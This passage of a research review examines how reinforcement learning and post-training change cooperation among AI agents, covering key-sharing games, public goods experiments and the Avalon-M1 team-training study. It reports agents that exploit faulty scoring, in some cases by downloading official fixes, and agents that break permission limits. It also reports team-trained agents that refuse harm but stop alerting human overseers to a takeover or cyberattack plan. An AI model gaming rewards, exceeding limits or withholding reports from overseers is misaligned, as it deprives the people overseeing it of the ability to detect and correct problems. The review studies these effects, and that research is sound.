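VDN (the value decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues) and COMA (which builds on difference rewards) are standard remedies for poor credit assignment, but both failed here. Agents using MAPPO, SAF and IPPO did learn to open their own doors. Agents using value decomposition methods sometimes dropped the key early in training, but later they either held on to it or avoided it.

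Training therefore removed a helpful act that agents had at first done by chance, even though a team reward depended on it. The value-splitting methods are weaker evidence than the others, because their agents also failed to open their own doors. These methods use Q-learning, and a single Q-learning agent succeeded less than half the time on an easier task with one key and one door. MAPPO gives stronger evidence, because its agents learned the individual part of the task and still stopped sharing the key.

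Dropping the key is useful only after the agent has opened its own door. Dropping it earlier can reduce the agent's reward by 0.5. Suppose an agent drops the key early and late equally often, and its partner uses a dropped key 10% of the time. A late drop gains 0.1 on average and an early one loses up to 0.5, so dropping the key could reduce the agent's reward by as much as 0.2 on average. If an agent hasn't learned to tell the two situations apart, training will discourage both kinds of drop. The partner then gets less practice at using the key, which makes a late drop worth even less.

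This cannot be the whole explanation. Malenfant and Richards tried telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key, which should have made the two situations easy to distinguish. The four methods they tested this way still did no better than random behaviour.

### Seeing one's own past actions

Once each agent could also see its own last action, separately trained policy-gradient agents opened both doors much more often than random agents did. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed with the same information. Malenfant and Richards reason that an agent needs to know that it dropped the key to connect the drop with the later reward. The order of events also mattered, since success fell almost to zero when they showed agents their last eight actions in a shuffled order.

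Even the successful agents showed large swings in how often they cooperated. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to each agent's partner changing as it learns, since the value of dropping the key depends on what the partner will do with it. They derived a correction term for the policy update that accounts for how the collective reward changes with the other agent's policy. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy, on the grounds that the best policy is the same for both agents.

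In longer runs of 26,000 games, policy-gradient agents that saw their last action reached a fairly high success rate with or without the correction. Self-correction gave the steadiest results. When the researchers reversed the sign of the self-correction term, agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it, so the term does more than reduce noise. Using it requires the developer to know which part of the reward is collective and which is individual, which may be difficult when a single test score covers both.

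They also changed the rewards of the policy-gradient agents that could see their last action:

- With only the individual reward, agents never achieved collective success, though they obtained a larger share of the reward available to them.
- With only the collective reward, they sometimes succeeded, but much less often than with both.
- An extra reward for dropping the key after opening the door made them learn faster, but did not make them reliable.
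- A penalty for holding the key after opening the door led them to avoid the key altogether.

The first result bears most directly on unrewarded cooperation. Agents that had opened their doors lost nothing by dropping the key, yet they stopped dropping it when no reward depended on it. The second result shows that an individual reward can support cooperation, probably because agents that learn to open their own doors become partners worth helping. The penalty result points to a risk for developers who want to punish poor handoffs, since an agent can avoid the punishment by not taking on the work.

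### From a dropped key to a handoff

The testing agent in the three-agent project is in much the same position when it has finished its tests and knows which ones it skipped. Telling the release agent takes only a few tokens, and both agents benefit from a working release if they share a reward for it. But the message helps only if the release agent acts on it, and the reward comes later, after many other actions that might have caused it. The odds formula predicts that an act will become more common if it increases the agent's reward later and sacrifices none now. The hidden gifts experiment shows that this prediction can fail when the learning method does not connect the act with the later reward.

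Most handoffs should be easier to learn than dropping the key because they are visible. A message usually names its sender, the receiver can ask for more detail, and a language model can normally see its own earlier actions in its context. The experiment better represents help that leaves no trace, such as tidying a shared folder or leaving a test server free for the next agent.

The agents also started with no concept of helping. Dropping a key was one of their six actions, and they had to discover its use by accident. A language model has been trained on many accounts of people sharing tools and leaving notes for colleagues, so it may help from the start, which gives a team reward something to reinforce. Jha and colleagues' language models did learn to share numbers under a team reward, although some of them already shared before training. But prior knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty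 of credit assignment, and training on individual rewards could erode a model's existing habit of helping.

Language models behave differently from these agents in a version of Cleanup. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, without training them on the game. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The agents could not talk to each other, but they kept notes between trials. They had to discover which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. Almost every model did better in the second trial than in the first, but several then got worse. Fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on.

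This decline came from the agents responding to what they had seen and written down, not from reinforcement learning on the game, since the models' weights stayed the same throughout. Some of the concentration may also have been a sensible division of labour, because different agents had learned to use different tools. When Guo and colleagues mixed five different models in one team, a single cooperative agent kept the apples growing by cleaning, which lowered its own score. If a developer trained these agents on their individual scores, that low score would discourage cleaning.

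## Cooperation before and after language-model training

A language model may already cooperate before any RL. To study how later training affects this, Liu and colleagues compare checkpoints from seven families of small open models in *Coopshift*. From each family, they test the base model (before any post-training), the fine-tuned model, and the model after a last stage of training on preferences or rewards.

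### Payoffs in the public goods game

In their version of the public goods game, each player has one unit to keep or contribute, and every contributed unit returns an amount α to each player. A player's payoff in one round is

u = 1 − a + α·k,

where a is 1 if the player contributes and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of contributors. With three players and α = 0.6, the payoffs are:

| | Neither of the others contributes | One of them does | Both do |
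|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| **Keep** | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

A player always earns 0.4 more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. But each player earns 1.8 if all three contribute, compared with 1.0 if all three keep their units.

A selfish player can do better by contributing when the game is repeated. Liu and colleagues told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and that the goal was to earn the most points in the long run. Suppose a player's partners contribute until someone defects, and then never contribute again. Defecting gains the player 0.4 points once, then loses 0.8 in every later round. With 99 more rounds expected, the total loss is about 79 points. A selfish model that expects such partners should therefore contribute, so a fall in cooperation doesn't simply mean that a model has become better at pursuing its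 own interest.

### Cooperation at three stages of training

Copies of the same checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds, and the prompt showed either the last two rounds or the last forty. The table shows how often they cooperated when the prompt showed forty rounds, averaged over the seven families and all the payoffs tested.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base model | After fine-tuning | After the last stage |
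|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common-pool resource | Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay to benefit the two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something everyone receives if anyone pays | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that succeeds only if enough others join | 87% | 76% | 78% |

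Some of these drops in cooperation are less harmful than they look. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer out of three is enough, so the ideal rate is 33%, and groups of base models often had more volunteers than they needed. Cooperation also fell after post-training in a sixth game, about trust, but it rose in the seventh, the traveler's dilemma. In that game, two players each claim an amount of money, and the one who claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Cooperating means claiming a lot. On a scale from 0 to 100, average claims rose from 40 for base models to 67 after fine-tuning, then fell to 62 after the last stage.

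The averages also include some base models whose choices hardly changed with the payoffs. In the public goods game, three of the seven (SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1, the parent of Tülu 3) contributed about 99% of the time whatever the value of α. But in the traveler's dilemma, the SmolLM2 base model claimed close to the minimum, which is the uncooperative choice. A model that tends to pick a particular answer label regardless of the payoffs could produce both results.

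These three families account for the whole fall in average contributions in the public goods game. In the other four, contributions rose from 28% to 38% after fine-tuning and to 47% after the last stage. The donation game gives better evidence of a real loss, because InternLM2 and Zephyr, whose base models gave about half the time or a little less, also gave less after fine-tuning.

Post-training also made models more sensitive to the cost of contributing. When α fell from 0.8 to 0.4, which triples the private cost, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points in base models and by about 10 in models from both later stages. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore come from models learning to take the payoffs into account.

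### When models see more of the past

Liu and colleagues mainly studied how seeing more past rounds affects a model's cooperation. On average across the six games with a yes-or-no choice, showing models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the last training stage.

Some of the same researchers had already found this effect in finished models. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds, and cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92% of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, but in 21% when it saw eighty. Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers kept the prompt equally long but replaced the real record with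 an invented cooperative one, so the content of the record matters, not just its length. In a long record, a single defection and any retaliation stay visible for many rounds, which makes it harder for the players to start cooperating again.

In *Coopshift*, most of the change appeared before any training on preferences or rewards, which is a problem for the idea that RL causes it. By the last stage, the models' decline in cooperation with longer history was 9.8 points larger than the base models'. Of that difference, 6.9 points (about 70%) were already present after supervised fine-tuning. The last stage added 2.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero with only seven families. The fine-tuning effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 13.7 points.

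Most of the last training stages didn't use RL. Four families used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers instead of rewarding its own attempts. Two used RL from human feedback, where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. Only DeepSeekMath used RL on a task, which was mathematics. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when models were shown forty rounds instead of two.

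| Family | Last stage | Base model | After fine-tuning | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | RL on mathematics | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | RL from human feedback | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| InternLM2 | RL from human feedback | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| OLMo-3 | DPO | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | DPO | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Tülu 3 | DPO | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
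| Zephyr | DPO | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |

On average, the last stage increased the decline by 4.5 points in the three RL families and 1.6 points in the four DPO families. The families within each group vary so much that this gap is weak evidence that RL and DPO differ in this effect.

### Two families trained on task rewards

The strongest evidence in *Coopshift* that training on task rewards reduces cooperation comes from DeepSeekMath. With forty rounds visible, its base model contributed to the public good 99% of the time, its fine-tuned model 36% and its RL model 4%. Volunteering fell from 97% to 41% to 14%. The base model's near-constant contributions may not mean much, but the fine-tuned model varied its answers, and cooperation fell much further after RL on mathematics, even though the games have nothing to do with mathematics. Nobody trained a second copy with a different reward, so something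 else about the RL stage could have caused the drop.

Nemotron-Cascade is a useful check because its developer released checkpoints from several later training stages, three of which used task rewards. Liu and colleagues tested all of these checkpoints on the six yes-or-no games.

| Checkpoint | What the latest training rewarded | Single decision | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
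| Base | Nothing (text prediction) | 58% | 61% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned | Nothing (example answers) | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Human-feedback RL | Answers people prefer | 51% | 59% | 39% |
| Instruction RL | Obeying explicit constraints | 66% | 68% | 56% |
| Mathematics RL | Correct answers | 63% | 69% | 58% |
| Code RL | Passing tests | 60% | 63% | 56% |
| Software RL | Repairs that resemble a reference repair | 60% | 65% | 54% |

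When models saw forty rounds, the three task-reward stages together lowered cooperation by less than 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Code RL, the stage most like training a coding agent, lowered cooperation by 6 points when models saw two rounds. But the largest changes came from fine-tuning, human feedback and instruction following. The final model cooperated about as often as the base model when it saw forty rounds.

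The two families may differ because of their training before the task rewards. DeepSeekMath went straight from fine-tuning on mathematics to RL on mathematics, while Nemotron-Cascade first had broad fine-tuning and two other kinds of RL. *RL's Razor* presents a theorem that RL settles on the successful policy closest to the starting one. This fits Nemotron-Cascade well and DeepSeekMath badly. With only one family showing each result, it's hard to say which is typical.

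### What models can pick up from example answers

If most of the change comes from fine-tuning, the example answers are a plausible cause. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) shows that such examples can teach habits nobody intended. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, the researchers traced several misplaced behaviours to patterns in the fine-tuning examples. Many of these patterns survived later RL.

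*Coopshift* also includes the Tülu 3 family, but nobody has traced its lower cooperation to particular training examples. Fine-tuning on many worked problems may teach a model to treat a game as an exam question, with the selfish textbook solution as the right answer.

A controlled experiment on opinions also suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's preferences more easily than RL does. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that mixed the views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture could remove a preference for one group, however strong. DPO and GRPO left more of the old preference in place, and in some cases no mixture was enough for GRPO to remove it. Survey opinions are quite different from cooperation, but the result makes it less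 surprising that the fine-tuning stage matters so much in *Coopshift*.

### Reasoning models and conventional models

Companies rely heavily on RL to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If these models cooperate less than conventional ones, RL might be the reason. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) compared the two kinds in a public goods game. Seven copies of one model played each game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish each other.

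On average, the conventional models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama-3.3-70B). Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer, which none of the conventional models did.

These models differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL or of reasoning. When the researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, its contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest, though the last figure comes from a single run.

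Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by changing only the prompt. In a one-round public goods game with four players and a pool that doubled, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first. Its weights were the same, so RL can't explain the drop. However, the steps may have pushed it towards selfishness. GPT-4o had written them, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

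Li and Shirado also compared released models in the same game:

| Conventional model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same model with extended thinking off and on. The difference was small, so a model can evidently reason at length and still contribute.

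More recent models seem to defect in one-round games whether or not they reason. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) nearly always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but kept its money in about 80% of public goods decisions.

GPT-4o had contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game, where a player also got back half of each unit contributed. The prompt is the most likely reason for the difference. *CoopEval* instructs every model to maximise its own points, and also asks GPT-4o to reason first. A model with that instruction should defect in a one-round game. The *CoopEval* result therefore shows that recent models follow the instruction competently, but gives little evidence of how they would behave if someone asked them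 to help a team.

The same models could still cooperate after training, and they did when doing so raised their own payoffs. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), their average payoff rose from 0.07 in single games to 0.59 when they played the same partners repeatedly and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues speculate that conventional models now defect too because companies train all their models on reasoning written by earlier models. If so, a model could learn to play selfishly by imitation, without any RL of its own.

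### A value that later training ignored

Training can also weaken a value that is absent from the training examples. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion towards animals. They fine-tuned one copy on general helpful answers and another on coding answers, with the same settings and 5,000 examples each. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. The starting model scored 60%, the copy trained on helpful answers scored 36%, and the copy trained on coding answers scored 65%, which is not significantly different from the starting score.

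Their explanation is that new training disturbs a value more when it covers similar topics. Answering general questions overlaps with discussing animals, but writing code hardly does. Documentation and handoffs, however, are part of software work, so coding data that leaves them out might weaken those habits in coding agents, even though training on code did not affect compassion.

The researchers also applied GRPO to copies of the starting model. On a larger, multilingual set of questions, where the starting model would score about 44%, the helpfulness copy scored 15% and the coding copy 30%. That looks like a bigger loss than fine-tuning caused, but the two copies had different reward models, and both rewards came from learned judgements of quality instead of tests. The two copies also scored only 28% and 26% on general moral reasoning, against 52% and 51% for the fine-tuned copies, so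 their answers may simply have got worse overall.

### Private costs and everyday help

A player that contributes to a public good in *Coopshift* loses between 0.2 and 0.6 of its one unit. A testing agent can send a message about skipped tests in a few tokens, often without losing any reward. If post-trained models withheld contributions only to avoid the loss, these games would be little evidence of whether agents would send such messages.

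But the cost explains only part of the gap between base and fine-tuned models. At the lowest cost, fine-tuned models contributed 43% of the time and base models 60%. At the highest cost, fine-tuned models contributed 34% of the time and base models 57%. Extending these trends to a cost of zero would still leave a gap of about 13 percentage points. However, nobody tested that case, and the gap is inflated by some base models that almost always contributed.

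The assurance game is more like ordinary teamwork, since each member benefits from joining the project if enough others join. Fine-tuned models cooperated about 10 points less than base models in this game and 40 points less in the donation game, where giving always lowers the giver's own payoff. Cooperation therefore seems to fall much less when the players' interests mostly align, which is some reason to expect that fine-tuning would reduce everyday help less than it reduces donations.

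The way the games present the choice also matters, because they tell a model how many points it will lose by cooperating, and both *Coopshift* and *CoopEval* make points the goal. When a teammate asks an agent at work which tests were skipped, the agent faces no such trade-off, and it usually has instructions to do the whole job well. It might still fail to answer because it doesn't notice what the teammate needs, and a game with two labelled options can't test for that. Experiments in which an agent loses nothing by helping are a better guide to such cases. The public goods game is a closer match when agents share a token budget or compete for time on a test server, because an agent that helps then gives up something it needs for its own score.

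## A team of language models trained on one shared reward

Developers train most language models, including those compared in *Coopshift*, to work alone. Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning instead trained a model to work in teams and gave each team a single reward for its joint result. They tested the model, Avalon-M1-Mini, at ten points during training. As training went on, agents offered each other more help but reported fewer problems to humans.

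### A lead agent and its specialists

Each task goes to a lead agent, the "CEO", which plans the work and hires up to eight specialists with roles such as data engineer or verifier. All the agents run on the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done. They share a file workspace and a message board with topic channels, and they can send each other direct messages. Any agent can see everything a teammate has read or written, including its reasoning.

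Zarov and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 120 billion parameters on about 38,000 examples from another model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 200 steps on 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own scoring. The tasks ranged from rebuilding well-known software in another programming language to betting on sports and writing research reports. About 90% of the training tokens came from teams, and the rest from a lead agent working alone.

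A team's reward is the sum of its agents' rewards on the task. In most environments, training compares 16 teams on the same task, much as GRPO compares single attempts, and gives every token a member wrote the team's advantage. The method does not estimate each agent's contribution.

A shared reward can still reinforce useful help. Suppose half of the 16 teams include a specialist who reviews the others' work, and 5 of those 8 teams succeed, compared with 3 of the other 8. With advantages of +1 for success and −1 for failure, teams with a reviewer average (5 − 3)/8 = +0.25 and teams without one average −0.25, so reviewing becomes more common. The update also reinforces any pointless messages that the teams with a reviewer happened to send. This effect averages out only over a lot of data, and the method needed large batches to work.

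Teams also had a time limit, which rose from 2 hours to just over 5 during training. In a typical step, 35–50% of attempts ran until time was up. The limit gives agents a reason to divide the work, because a team can earn more in the same time by working in parallel. But time spent on anything other than the work can also lower the reward.

### More help inside the team

The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%. The share containing a peer review, meaning a message giving a verdict on a teammate's work, rose from 40% to 67%. A helper shares in whatever the team gains, so neither behaviour is unrewarded cooperation.

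Part of the increase comes from longer runs, which grew from an average of 1.3 hours to 2.5. If the hourly rate of reviews had stayed the same, the extra time alone would have raised the share of runs with at least one review from 40% to about 63%. The same calculation for help gives a rise from 10% to only 18%, so longer runs explain little of that increase.

Token use is better evidence that reviewing increased. By the end of training, agents used about 2,900 tokens per hour writing and reading reviews, up from 900. The share of hires in reviewing roles also doubled, from 13% to 26%. Teams also wrote reviews on tasks outside training, with 64–87% producing one by the end.

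A run counts as one with help if an agent offers it, whether or not anyone accepts and whether or not the help is any good. In one run, a specialist offered to write the missing parts of a decompression program or to leave them to someone else. Some help clearly worked. A test engineer traced a failing test to a teammate's function and suggested a fix, and the program scored 36 out of 37 after the teammate applied it. But in a chemistry task, an agent wrongly corrected a teammate.

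It is also unclear how much the extra communication improved results. On average over 14 benchmarks, a team with up to eight specialists scored less than a point above the best answer selected from eight agents that worked separately. The team finished nearly twice as fast, which may be its main advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the team scored 41.6%, lower than the 48.3% the lead agent scored alone.

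Jha and colleagues have more direct evidence that a team reward can strengthen useful communication. In their maze task, teams trained with messages succeeded 19 percentage points more often than teams trained without them. In their number task, some teams settled early in training on having each agent send one broadcast. These teams succeeded about 30 points more often than teams that used direct messages, on the same problems and with the same policy, so the team reward had a clear advantage to reinforce. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the offers of help in Avalon-M1.

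In Avalon-M1's long tasks, teams that spent almost no time coordinating and teams that spent more than 40% of their time on it both scored below average. The differences were small, and the teams that coordinated most may have faced harder problems. Still, the results fit the view that training on a shared reward strengthens cooperation within a team only as far as cooperating raises the reward.

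### Cooperation in games outside training

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether training on a shared reward made the model more cooperative in general. In a public goods game, where contributing helps the group at the giver's expense, agents gave 49% of their money at training step 50, the first checkpoint tested. The share rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and was 50–53% at the last three checkpoints.

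Whether training appears to have reduced giving depends on the starting point. Giving fell by more than a third compared with step 100, but did not change significantly compared with step 50. Nobody tested the model before RL, so its initial level of giving is unknown.

At every checkpoint, agents began the game generously, but from step 150 onwards, contributions often collapsed as the game went on. Nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of these games, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training, so even the later checkpoints could sustain cooperation when it was enforced.

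Cooperation declined more clearly in the stag hunt. Eight agents each choose between joining a hunt, which succeeds only if at least six join, and taking a smaller guaranteed reward. Everyone does best if the hunt succeeds, so a selfish agent will join if it trusts the others to join. The share of agents that joined fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

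By step 150, nearly all agents cited the safety of the guaranteed reward, up from 84% at step 50, but explicitly self-interested language did not become more common. After a failed hunt, agents expected too few others to join the next one, which made another failure more likely. If each agent had joined independently 56% of the time, about 24% of hunts would have had the six agents needed to succeed. About half succeeded, which suggests that some groups kept cooperating while others gave up together.

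Even a coding agent that wants its team to succeed could stop writing careful handoffs for the same reason, because a handoff is useful only if the next agent reads it. But agents can usually ask their teammates what they plan to do, and a late answer seldom ruins a project the way a missing hunter ruins a hunt.

Training also made agents less hostile to outsiders. In another game, agents could spend tokens to harm a rival team. They spent 56% of their tokens this way at step 50, about 2% at steps 150–165 and 10–12% in the last checkpoints. The share they kept for themselves rose from 20% to around half. They never put more than 1% into a fund that would have benefited both teams.

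### Refusing harm without reporting it

The biggest declines came in two of three scenarios about human oversight. In one, a group of agents could take control from its human overseers. In another, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. In the third, a company wanted its engineers to approve a misleading safety report. Each scenario gave agents a way to alert people outside the group.

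| Scenario | Measure of reporting | Step 50 | During training | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs in which any agent raised a concern with the official or committee overseeing the agents | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
| Cyberattack | Runs in which any agent alerted the team running the evaluation | 77% | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |
| Misleading safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, then 68% at step 190 | 53% |

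The agents still almost always refused to do harm. In 300 runs with 2,400 agents, no agent took control from humans. At least 99% of engineers refused to approve the report at every checkpoint, and no agent joined the cyberattack.

The first two declines are larger than they may look, because a run counts as reported if even one agent makes a report. If eight agents decide independently, a reporting rate of 7% per run means fewer than one agent in a hundred reports. With only 30 runs per checkpoint, the true rate could be as high as about 10% even when the result is 0%, but the fall from 77% is far too large to be chance variation.

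The agents could still recognise the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, but the agents sent almost no reports from step 150 onwards. At step 170, one agent objected on the group's own message board that the plan broke the rules and said it would not take part. Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "organisational insularity", in which agents recognise a problem and refuse to join in but do not tell anyone outside the group.

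For checkpoints up to step 180 in the cyberattack scenario, the model from step 150 played the agents that applied the pressure. At the last three checkpoints, the model under test played them. This change can't explain the collapse in reporting, which happened while the step-150 model still played those agents. It may have contributed to a later drop in the share of runs in which any agent considered alerting the team, which fell to 70% at step 200.

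### Was the missing reward the cause?

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded it. The contrast with help inside the team supports this, since a message to a teammate could raise the team's reward but a message to an outside official could not. Over thousands of tasks, the agents may have learned to solve every problem within the team and carried this habit into the tests.

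However, if agents never had a chance to report to an outside official during training, rewards could not have directly discouraged such reports, just as with the release agent's warning about a failed backup. The decline must then have been a side effect of something else the agents learned, and the hypothesis does not specify what.

Refusing to do harm apparently earned no reward either, yet it did not visibly decline. This may be because refusing only requires an agent not to do something, while reporting takes an extra step. Refusal also started so close to 100% that a decline would be hard to see. If training cut the odds of both acts by a factor of ten, an act that agents performed half the time would fall to 9%, while one they performed 99.9% of the time would fall only to 99%. Stable refusal is reassuring about how the agents behaved in these tests, but training may still have weakened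 their underlying tendency to refuse.

The third scenario fits the hypothesis less well. Reports to the regulator fell by almost half and then returned to their original level, although Zarov and colleagues had not begun to reward them. Giving in the public goods game also fell midway through training and recovered around the same time. A temporary change in the model might have affected both. The training was also changing, with longer deadlines, larger batches, new environments and repairs to faulty ones. With a single training run, it's impossible to tell which of these mattered, or whether a second run would show the same dip.

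### Other possible causes

Training on task results could cause the decline whether or not the agents work in teams. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies agents that can earn more reward by breaking restrictions. Before training, the agents completed a task safely under restricted permission in 72.9% of attempts. They did so in 25.0% after training on the task reward alone, and in 91.7% when violations also carried a penalty. The study measures obedience to limits, which is different from telling a human about a problem, but it shows that training on a task reward can make agents behave less safely when unsafe behaviour earns more reward.

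*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), however, concludes that RL on answers a program can check can improve reasoning without weakening a model's safety. The two results are compatible if training mainly weakens the safeguards that keep a model from earning reward. Avalon-M1's stable refusals fit this explanation, but its decline in reporting needs another, since no reports reduced the agents' reward in training.

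Agents that repeatedly run out of time before the deadline may learn to drop every message that does not advance the task, including reports in a test with no time pressure. The agents' reasoning did become terser during training, which Zarov and colleagues tentatively attribute to time pressure. But a general habit of brevity can't be the full explanation, because agents wrote more in the stag hunt as training went on, and offered each other more help.

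The tools may also have mattered. Training penalised failed tool calls, which could make an agent wary of an unfamiliar reporting tool. It also gave specialists a tool for reporting to the lead agent, so they may have come to treat an internal report as enough. If so, they kept the habit of reporting but wrongly reported only to the lead agent.

Another possibility is that each agent left it to another member to alert a human, because training had taught the agents to divide work. Something similar happened in a survival scenario in which two of eight agents had to sacrifice themselves for the rest. Enough agents volunteered at every checkpoint up to step 190. But at step 200, in 2 of 30 runs, most of the agents chosen by lot declined to go, nobody took their place, and the whole group was lost.

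The model sometimes earned rewards by cheating. Zarov and colleagues made 305 repairs to their environments during the run, and many of the faults had let agents see the answers or collect points without doing the work. In one software environment, agents downloaded the official fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others 0.05. An agent that had reported the loophole instead of using it would have given up those points. Experiments on reward hacking have found that such cheating can lead to wider misconduct, but Avalon-M1's refusals suggest that any effect here was narrower.

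### Training runs that would separate the causes

The most useful missing experiment would train another copy of the same fine-tuned model on the same environments, with as much computation, but always alone. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to run it. Jha and colleagues trained single agents and teams under matched conditions, along with teams that had individual rewards, but did not test whether any of these agents would report a problem to a human.

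If the single-agent copy stopped reporting to the same extent, team training would not be needed to explain the decline. If it kept reporting, something about the team would be responsible, but the experiment would not show what. Nor could it test whether the missing reward was the cause, because neither copy would earn anything for a report. That would take further copies, each with one change to the original team training:

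| Possible cause | Change to the team training | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting earns no reward | Add problems worth reporting, with a reward for reports in one copy and none in another | Only the rewarded copy keeps reporting |
| Messages that don't advance the task waste time | Remove the deadline | Reporting falls less |
| Failed tool calls carry a penalty | Remove the penalty | Reporting falls less |
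| Internal reports replace external ones | Remove the tool for reporting to the lead agent | Agents report outside more often |
| Agents learn to exploit faulty scoring | Use only repaired environments | Reporting falls less |

The unrewarded copy in the first row matters because meeting such problems in training might be enough to sustain reporting. Without that copy, a developer could wrongly attribute this effect to the reward.

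Researchers could check whether agents leave reporting to each other by giving the finished team-trained model each scenario twice, once in a group and once alone. If it reported only when alone, it would still have the habit, and being in a group would be suppressing it. Researchers would need to test every copy before RL begins, use the same simulated partners throughout, and repeat each kind of training several times to see whether a recovery like the one in the third scenario happens by chance.

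Even then, the results might not carry over to the most advanced models. Avalon-M1-Mini is much smaller, and its RL used several orders of magnitude less computation. More training could deepen the decline in reporting or reverse it. In the third scenario, reporting both rose and fell within 200 steps.

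## Whether released models help when helping costs nothing

Reporting a problem or answering a teammate usually takes an agent time, so an agent that stays silent may just be busy. Yadav and colleagues ruled out that explanation by simulating a company in which agents can share information without giving anything up. Some of the released models they tested still withheld it.

### A company where sharing is free

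Ten copies of one model work together for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four particular pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task for $10,000 of imaginary revenue and then gets a new task.

A public directory lists who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit tasks as often as it likes. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. The revenue from a task goes to the agent that submits it, but every agent is prompted to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

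The best way to do this is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, answer every request and submit each task as soon as possible. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed these rules averaged 204, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling.

The experiment covered eight models, all from 2025, with five runs each. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling in the normal game and then in two versions where software took over part of the exchange. The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send pieces that nobody asked for.

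| Model | Requests answered | Normal game | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108% | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 30% | 86% | 26% |
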